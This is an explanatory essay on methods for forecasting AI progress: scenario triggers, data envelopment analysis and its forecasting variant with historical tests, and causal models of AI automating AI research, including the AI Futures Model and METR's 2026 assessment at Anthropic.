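Unlike a Delphi panel, scenario planners don't have to agree on a most likely future, so they can include a development that most experts consider improbable and that a median would hide. But vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. If a story consists of five developments, each with an 80% chance given those before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Many scenarios also have no dates or numbers, so nobody can later check how accurate they were. *AI 2027* was an exception. It gave dated forecasts, so readers could find specific errors in it.

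In 2026, RAND advised planners to structure scenarios with AI forecasts and to set triggers for reassessment. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that would lead planners to reopen the plan. With triggers, planners can use a forecast to test whether the plan's assumptions still hold.

For example, suppose a planner in March 2025 based a plan on METR's original time-horizon trend and decided to reopen it when the whole 95% interval for some model lay above the trend line. In November 2025 the line was at about 2.6 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost twice as high, but its interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the planner would have waited. In February 2026 the line was at about 3.4 hours and the interval for Opus 4.6 began at about 6 hours, so the planner would have reconsidered. This was less than a year after adopting the plan and well before AI systems reached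 tasks that take people a work week.

A looser rule would have reacted sooner but might also have responded to noise, and it is easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the data. Planners can reduce the risk of hindsight bias by writing down the trigger and their planned response beforehand. They also need a measure that will stay reliable for the length of the plan. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable estimates with Claude Mythos Preview, the next model on the chart, so a planner who relied on them alone would have had one clear warning and then no usable measurements for several months.

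## Can the frontier be forecast from inputs and outputs?

A company can raise its models' benchmark scores by finding better training methods, or by using the same methods with far more computing power. A trend in scores alone doesn't show which of these happened. Frontier methods compare each product's inputs with its outputs. They estimate the best result anyone has achieved with given resources, then measure how fast that best result improves.

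Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes introduced the main frontier method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), in 1978 to compare the efficiency of organizations. Hospitals, for example, use staff and money to treat many kinds of patient, and DEA can compare them without anyone deciding how many hip operations equal one heart operation.

### How data envelopment analysis works

Take three invented AI models, each tested on the same benchmark. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ operations.

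| Model | Training compute | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% |
| B | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 50% |

Neither A nor B beats C on both measures, because A has a lower score and B used more compute. DEA therefore compares C with a blend of A and B. A blend of one-third A and two-thirds B uses 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 4 = 3 units of compute, the same as C, and scores 1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 70 = 60%. C's score would have to rise by a factor of 60/50 = 1.2 to match the blend. Its efficiency score is the inverse of that factor, or 83%. No blend beats A or B, so both have efficiency scores of 100%, and the line between them is the frontier.

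With more products and more measures, a computer finds the best blend by linear programming, a standard technique for making a quantity as large or small as possible within a set of linear limits. To judge product k, it chooses a weight λ for every product j so as to

maximize φ, subject to

Σ λ_j x_j ≤ x_k

Σ λ_j y_j ≥ φ × y_k

Σ λ_j = 1, with no λ_j below zero.

Here x is the input and y the output. The first condition limits the blend to no more input than product k uses, and the second requires it to produce at least φ times k's output. Each extra input or output adds a condition of the same kind. The analyst can also calculate the least compute that would have been enough to reach C's score. A blend of two-thirds A and one-third B reaches 50% with 2 units instead of C's 3, so C's efficiency by this measure is 67%.

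The original DEA did not require the weights to add up to 1, so it could triple both A's compute and its score, implying that 3 units of compute should give a score of 120%. A 1984 revision added this requirement, which allows for diminishing returns.

DEA doesn't need fixed weights for different qualities, unlike the composite scores that engineers built for jet engines. If one model scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in coding, and another with the same compute scores the reverse, both are on the frontier. A third model with 50% in each is below the frontier, because an equal blend of the first two would score 60% in each. The drawback is that a product can reach the frontier by being the best at one thing, even if nobody needs it.

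Nobody can build a model that is one-third A and two-thirds B, so the frontier between them is a guess. Krivonozhko, Førsund and Lychev (2018), in *Frontier improvement in the DEA models*, note that DEA estimates a continuous frontier from a finite number of cases, and that its outer edges have no support in the data. In the example, the frontier stays flat at 70% beyond B because no model used more compute. A forecaster asking what a model trained with 10 units could do would learn only that an existing model has reached 70%.

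### Which language models are efficient?

*Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applied DEA to 14 language models, some trained at several settings, for a total of 24 versions. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of adjustable parameters. The outputs were the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension, and how fast the model processed test examples.

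Four versions were efficient when the researchers allowed for diminishing returns. Two were versions of RoBERTa, a neural network, with GLUE scores of 83% and 82%. The other two were very simple baseline programs, one of which scored only 41% but reached the frontier because it was small and quick. When the researchers did not allow for diminishing returns, only the two simple programs were efficient, and the better RoBERTa version's efficiency fell from 100% to 50%.

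These results are useful to someone with a small budget, but they show that efficiency can differ widely from capability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the inputs and outputs is subjective. They used only two of each, following a rule of thumb that an analysis needs at least twice as many cases as measures. With fewer cases, nearly everything comes out efficient. Their study compared models at one point in time and made no forecast.

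### From efficiency to a forecast

Researchers at Portland State University extended DEA to forecasting in 2001, and Inman (2004), in *Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, developed the method in a dissertation with tests on database systems and microprocessors. The method, known as TFDEA, has four steps:

1. For each release date, run DEA on the products available by then. A product that no blend can beat is state of the art at its release.
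2. Run DEA again with every product available today, and find the factor φ by which the present frontier surpasses each of those older products.
3. Turn each factor into a yearly rate, φ^(1/years), and average the rates.
4. Measure how far a planned product lies beyond today's frontier, and calculate how long the frontier will take to get there at the average rate.

Suppose a model was state of the art at its release with a score of 60%, and two years later another model scores 90% with the same compute. The frontier score at that level of compute has risen by a factor of 1.5, which implies improvement of about 22% a year, since the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22.

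For the last step, Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, give the example of a product planned for 2013 when the best products of 2011 offer only 60% of its performance. The frontier has to improve by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. If it has been improving by 15% a year, this will take

ln 1.67 / ln 1.15 = 3.7 years.

Counting from 2011, the product should arrive in the second half of 2014, so a 2013 launch looks too ambitious.

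But the frontier includes products from several years, and 2011 may not be the right date to count from. Inman's version uses the average release date of the products in the blend, weighted by their shares. However, different blends can match a product equally well. In the example, one blend has an average date of 2010.4 and another of 2008.5, so the forecast for the planned product is 2014 or 2012. Unless the analyst adds a rule for choosing between them, the forecast can depend on which software solves the problem.

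### Tests on aircraft and supercomputers

*Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2006) tested TFDEA by using fighters that first flew from 1944 to 1959 to predict when seven later ones would fly, given their top speed, reliability, payload and missile range. The frontier had advanced by an average of 6.9% a year. The F-15 required a 3.3-fold improvement on a blend of earlier aircraft dated 1956, which takes 18 years at that rate, so the forecast was 1974. The next table compares the TFDEA forecasts with those of a regression on the same four characteristics.

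| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964 | 1959 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977 | 1963 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978 | 1976 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974 | 1968 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1972 | 1968 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976 | 1972 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1978 | 1975 |
| Average error | | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

TFDEA was clearly more accurate than the regression, but the regression was a weak baseline. An analyst who knew only that all seven aircraft would fly between 1960 and 1982, and who guessed the midpoint of 1971 for each, would also have been wrong by 3.7 years on average. Unlike the analyst, TFDEA didn't use the end date of the period, but it did use the exact specifications of aircraft that nobody had designed in 1960.

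The model made its largest error on the F-5E because it left out flying range. The plane looked advanced on the four characteristics in the model, but its designers had achieved them by accepting a very short range. A model of later fighters would also need a measure of stealth, as Inman and colleagues note, and an analyst in 1960 could hardly have included one.

Results for airliners were worse. Lim and colleagues used aircraft released up to 2007 to forecast four later ones and were wrong by 5.2 years on average. They forecast the Boeing 787-9 for 2022, but in their data it was released in 2013. It was less than 5% beyond the old frontier, but the frontier had been moving at only about 0.2% a year, so the method translated this small gap into two decades of progress. These errors come from the more successful rule for choosing between equally good blends. The opposite rule raises the average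 error to 6.3 years for airliners and 4.4 for fighters, and moves the F-14's forecast from 1977 to 1980.

Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014) made a real forecast rather than a hindcast. In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, they used TFDEA to predict when a supercomputer would reach exascale, or 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Such a machine would also have to use energy much more efficiently. They forecast a date between early 2021 and late 2022. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass that speed on the TOP500, the standard public ranking.

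This is a good result for a forecast made more than seven years ahead. In 2007 and 2008, forecasters who extended the speed trend of the top-ranked machines had expected exascale by 2018. The comparison isn't quite fair because they were forecasting further ahead, but including energy efficiency probably helped. The forecast is still only one success, on a technology with twenty years of steady progress and published specifications.

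A single rate can also hide differences between kinds of product. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting* (Lim and Anderson, 2014) calculated separate rates for different product niches, which made forecasts more accurate in hold-out tests on six earlier applications. Someone forecasting AI might similarly calculate one rate for small models that run on a phone and another for the largest models, but each niche would then have fewer products from which to estimate a rate.

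### The best score at a given compute

Researchers have used TFDEA on products ranging from battle tanks to flat-panel displays, but there is no known TFDEA forecast of AI capability. The closest recent work, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses a different method to estimate a frontier, the score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Pre-training is a model's main training run, before its developers refine it for particular uses. The data cover about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and about 2,400 that the team tested itself. Nearly all were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

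A DEA frontier passes through the most extreme cases, so a single faulty result can move it. Zhang and colleagues found outliers in every model family, and instead estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute don't exceed. They described this boundary with an S-curve:

boundary score = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and y₀ + L is its ceiling. The fit penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for each point by which a model scores above it as for each point by which one scores below. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models are above it. Scores level off here as compute grows, and the curve contains no date at which progress over time should slow.

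At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the boundary lasts, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Two points is a large miss when only 2% of models should be above the curve, because if 96% are below it, twice as many as intended are above it. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute and used the same score for every model.

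Results from the models that the researchers tested themselves, some released as late as March 2026, give stronger support. About a year after the leaderboard closed, these models' best scores were still below the older boundary on most benchmarks.

Mathematics was the main exception, as its boundary kept rising, mostly among models with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the mathematics score within reach of a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period. On MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, the score rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases probably came from extra compute, since developers now train models of the same size on much more text. But the mathematics boundary also rose at fixed compute, so better training methods must have contributed.

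Such a boundary is a practical guide for someone with a fixed budget, and refitting it takes relatively little testing. The researchers came close to the full result with about 20% of the testing budget. But the boundary is a poor guide to the next frontier model. The researchers checked it only over the range of compute that both periods shared, not on larger training runs. By design, it also sets aside the top 2% of models, which may be the ones that matter most to someone forecasting the best AI systems.

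### Obstacles to a frontier forecast of AI

Companies often don't publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so Zhang and colleagues could include closed models in their analysis of GPQA only when a compute figure was available. Outside estimates can help, but ordinary DEA treats every number as exact. If an outsider estimated model C's compute at 1.5 units instead of the true 3, C would move from 83% efficiency to the frontier, and other models would look worse by comparison. Stochastic DEA allows for such errors but requires assumptions about their size.

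Forecasters would also have to choose an output measure whose ratios are meaningful. Benchmark scores work badly because they saturate at 100%. In the earlier example the frontier rose from 60% to 90%, and another improvement by the same factor would take it to 135%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids that limit, but its zero point is arbitrary. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5's capability is 1.66 times GPT-4's. Moving the zero point down by 10 units would reduce that ratio to 1.09 and lower the estimated rate of progress.

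METR's time horizon does have a true zero, but if it is the only output and every model gets the same input, TFDEA adds little to ordinary extrapolation. For example, both methods give the same yearly rate for the rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The aircraft tests had the same limitation. Their data did not include cost, so the researchers gave every aircraft an input of 1 and compared only performance.

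Adding training compute as an input would make fuller use of the method but can leave some models without a score. If a new model used only half a unit of compute, no blend of A, B and C would use as little, and the linear programme would have no solution. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (2018) offers a modified score for such cases, which could be common in AI because developers keep finding ways to get good results from smaller training runs. A forecast for a future year would also need an estimate of how much compute developers will have by then.

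The hardest problem is an input that nobody has yet thought to record. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more compute at run time. In an analysis based on training compute, they would appear as a sudden, unexplained jump in the frontier. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training method could lift their boundary in the same way, and that they would notice only when too many later models exceeded it. After seeing the jump from reasoning models, an analyst could add run-time compute as a second input. But earlier models used very little of it, so the analyst could learn almost nothing from their results about how much a further tenfold increase would add.

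## What do models of the causes of progress add?

Data envelopment analysis takes an AI model's training compute as given and compares it with the model's performance. It can't explain why companies will have more compute next year, or why they get better results from the same amount. A causal model is meant to explain both. If it identifies the causes correctly, it can forecast a change in the pace of progress before that change appears in any trend.

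Most causal models of AI progress use a quantity known as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency measures how much more each unit of compute can do than on some starting date because of better algorithms. If a company uses three times as much compute as last year and its methods are four times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Companies can buy more compute, but better algorithms come from researchers, who also need compute to test their ideas. AI systems now do part of this research, so AI capability contributes to its own growth.

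### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics is a method for calculating the results of circular causes like this one. The engineer Jay Forrester developed it at MIT in the 1950s to study how companies behave. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to or drains it. Software efficiency is a stock, and each year's improvements are a flow into it. When a stock affects its own flow, the two form a feedback loop.

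Suppose a company's researchers need 12 months to double software efficiency. If their speed and the difficulty of the work stay the same, every later doubling also takes 12 months, which is steady exponential growth. Now suppose each doubling makes AI systems better at research, which raises the company's research speed by 25%. The second doubling then takes 12/1.25 = 9.6 months. But good ideas may get harder to find, so that each doubling takes more work than the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes in four cases.

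| Doubling | No loop | Loop | Loop, each doubling 25% harder | Loop, each doubling 50% harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.6 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.7 | 12 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.1 | 12 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.9 | 12 | 24.9 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 60 | 89 |

With the loop alone, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 60 months. Efficiency can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the calculation would have to slow the doublings before then. If each doubling is 25% harder than the last, the diminishing returns exactly cancel the loop's effect. Growth then looks exponential even though AI does more of the work over time, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a loop. If each is 50% harder, growth slows despite the loop.

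### Forecasts based on the human brain

The first causal forecasts of AI had no such loop. Forecasters estimated how much calculation the human brain does and worked out when computers would match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to forecast human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated the compute needed to train a model comparable to the brain. It then projected when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, growing budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to have that impact.

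Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based estimate but added a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up research. It originally predicted 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a more detailed model in December 2025. It uses METR's time horizon instead of the brain to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate research. The forecast has three stages:

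1. AI automates coding. The model extends the time-horizon trend until AI becomes an "Automated Coder", which means that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which makes human researchers unnecessary.
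3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of what is possible.

The model uses the same calculation in all three stages. Forecasts of compute and staff come from outside the model. At each step, the model calculates how much coding AI can do, how good its research taste is and how much this speeds up research. Faster research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute and makes the AI more capable at the next step. The simulation runs many times with different parameter values.

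Whether progress explodes in the third stage depends on the same competing effects as in the table above. With the median parameters, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last, as in the table's last column. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

METR has measured AI models' time horizons, but nobody can measure how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The project acknowledges that data support only some of the forecasting model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

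The forecast depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's own version gave 2029 with accelerating doublings and 2034 with a constant doubling time. A constant doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace, gave 2030.

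Changes to the model's structure have moved its forecasts as much as new data have. With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The new model moved that to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting the compute for experiments added another, and new parameter values added the last.

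Part of this change came from correcting two mistakes. The old model had assumed that software efficiency never gets harder to improve, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever. A programming error had also exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Finding the first mistake required a causal model, because a fitted curve contains no explicit assumption about diminishing returns to check. But the corrections also show how much a causal forecast can change when nothing in the world has changed.

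The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite time horizon. It proposed estimating the arrival date from two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

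They preferred coding uplift. Their method subtracts 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and extrapolates the doubling time of the excess. If engineers now work twice as fast with AI and the excess doubles every six months, it will grow from 1 to 9 in about 19 months, making them ten times as fast. Coding uplift is closer than a time horizon to the input the model requires, but there are few good measurements of it.

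### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight in about 15 hours of work and published it in February 2026. It predicts f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the remaining tasks, and he assumes that AI never holds them up. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can therefore do the rest twice as fast, and in general research labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Software efficiency S then grows at the rate

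growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

where L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves its growth rate unless research effort increases.

A second equation completes the feedback loop by making f rise with effective compute, along an S-curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The table gives the assumptions, which METR describes as educated guesses drawn from other models and conversations.

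| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Fraction of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that raises this fraction from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share of α + ζ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
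| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The date depends mainly on β and on how readily better AI turns into more automation. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase in effective compute, based on the two ends of the third range in the table. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant pace, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

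Labour has a surprisingly weak effect. In the middle of the assumed ranges, α is about 0.21, so multiplying research labour by 100 raises research output only 2.6-fold. Ordinary growth in compute multiplies output by 1.9 every year, so the model can predict enormous growth in research output even though AI never automates everything in it.

Kwa made several assumptions that push the forecast later. The model doesn't use time horizons, so an accelerating trend in them can't bring its dates forward, and AI's research taste in the model doesn't improve separately from its other skills. The similar dates from the two models show that the conclusion holds even after a good deal of simplification. They are much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because Kwa's model is a simplified version of the other and relies on many of the same guesses.

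### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the loop at one company. METR used test scores to estimate a roughly twofold speedup. It also examined staffing data and training compute, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

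*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) explains that Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

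METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain why it has lasted. Ruling out other causes matters because AI still did little research at the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024.

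Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but not what the material was. It also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

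Some of the public evidence comes from employees' own estimates. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, the newspaper also reports, developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

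METR later estimated that newer tools made developers about 20% faster, but by then its trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the data probably understated the gain. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time for any one task hard to interpret. METR described both problems in its winter progress report.

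Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple causal model to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so all the extra growth has to come from software efficiency. With the growth rates in Kwa's model, efficiency would have to grow about 2.6 times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

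Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes research output proportional to the square root of labour. Labour must then increase by 2.6², or about sevenfold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the staff's estimate of twelvefold.

The match depends heavily on the assumed exponent. With Kwa's middle value for α, the same 2.6-fold increase needs about 90 times as much labour. Part of the difference arises because Cotra's tenfold gain means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth more than ten times as many researchers, whereas labour in Kwa's model is closer to a headcount. Neither exponent comes from a measurement, so the agreement with the staff's estimate is weak confirmation.

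*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separately tested research taste, which is key to the later stages of the AI Futures Model, by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the models' coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each run had up to 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. The benchmark compares how much compute a model needed to reach a given score with how much the best human attempt needed, based on attempts by 24 experts.

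Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have doubled at a steady rate throughout, about every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because when extra experiments add little, it takes a lot more compute to raise a score slightly. If doubling the compute raises a score by only 5%, a model that scores 5% higher with the same compute counts as twice as efficient.

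The efficiency figure is more useful for a causal model, because research taste acts as a multiplier on the compute available for experiments. However, the researchers had already chosen the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test another part of research taste, which is deciding which problems are worth solving.

### Chips, electricity and money

Both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model take the growth of compute as an input. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is much slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but very close to the 2.6-fold growth that Kwa assumed, so chip sales so far give no reason to move his forecast to a later date.

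Keeping up that pace will be harder. Three years of 2.6-fold annual growth would multiply compute by almost 18, but the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will only double their electricity use by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than local grids can supply. More efficient chips can make up some of the difference, and one company can take a larger share of the world's compute, but neither efficiency nor share can keep rising indefinitely.

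Companies also need investors to pay for the chips. The main index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) describes worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but companies order chips and buildings years ahead, so any effect on compute would be delayed.

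In system dynamics, money forms another loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for the compute to improve AI further. Neither model includes this loop, so the fall in share prices affects their forecasts only if someone changes the compute figures by hand. By a rough calculation, if compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold. With the middle value for how readily better AI turns into more automation, automation would then take about 6.5 years to go from 50% to 99%, instead of 5.1. The true delay would be longer because researchers would also have less compute for experiments, which this calculation leaves out.

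METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, although its view changed several times as it received more data. METR and the energy agency could both be right, because a leading company may have enough compute for a year even if the whole industry can't keep expanding at the same rate until 2030.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's responses to a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Once the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its roadmap, an equipment maker could plan for the next generation of chips because it expected the rest of the industry to be ready on time.

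METR's time-horizon chart may have a similar effect through investment. The Indian Express describes investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is ending, AI companies competing for higher scores, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising. If a rising line attracts money that pays for more compute, the trend partly sustains itself, and doubts about the trend could reduce investment and slow it. But companies had other reasons to invest, including fast-growing revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending the chart caused.

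*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report first drafted mainly by language models, recommends that independent groups stress-test influential models of AI progress because these models increasingly shape expectations and investment. It calls for forecasters to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. An AI company that needs investors has an interest in a forecast of rapid growth.

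A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. If companies or governments slowed AI development, forecasts of rapid progress would be wrong even if they described the causes correctly. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates therefore assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

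### Are the extra parameters worth it?

With a causal model, forecasters can estimate things that they can't get from a trend, such as how much a chip shortage would delay the automation of research. They can also see which part of a forecast went wrong. For example, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

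Capability was behind the scenario's schedule, but its effect on research was ahead. Either AI of a given capability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate of that effect is too high. Forecasters using only a trend in benchmark scores would not have noticed the mismatch.

The project's forecasters largely accepted the estimate. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's study, he and his colleagues all judged that one would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Changing a forecast this much after one study of one company is risky when readers can't see the study's main evidence. But direct evidence about the loop was so scarce that even a rough measurement deserved considerable weight.

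Each new cause also adds at least one number to estimate. For older technologies, models that combined two causes fitted past costs well but forecast worse than models with one. Those models could be tested on decades of data. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because automation of research is the main effect in the model and AI had automated very little research before 2025.

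The most valuable quantities to measure would be the fraction of tasks AI can do and how fast that fraction rises, which link capability to research. Kwa suggests repeating trials of how much AI speeds up developers, or giving older AI models the jobs that people now give to newer ones. Companies could also publish more about how their staff use AI. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has released less detailed data of this kind than OpenAI, so the company with the strongest reported acceleration is also one of the hardest to check.
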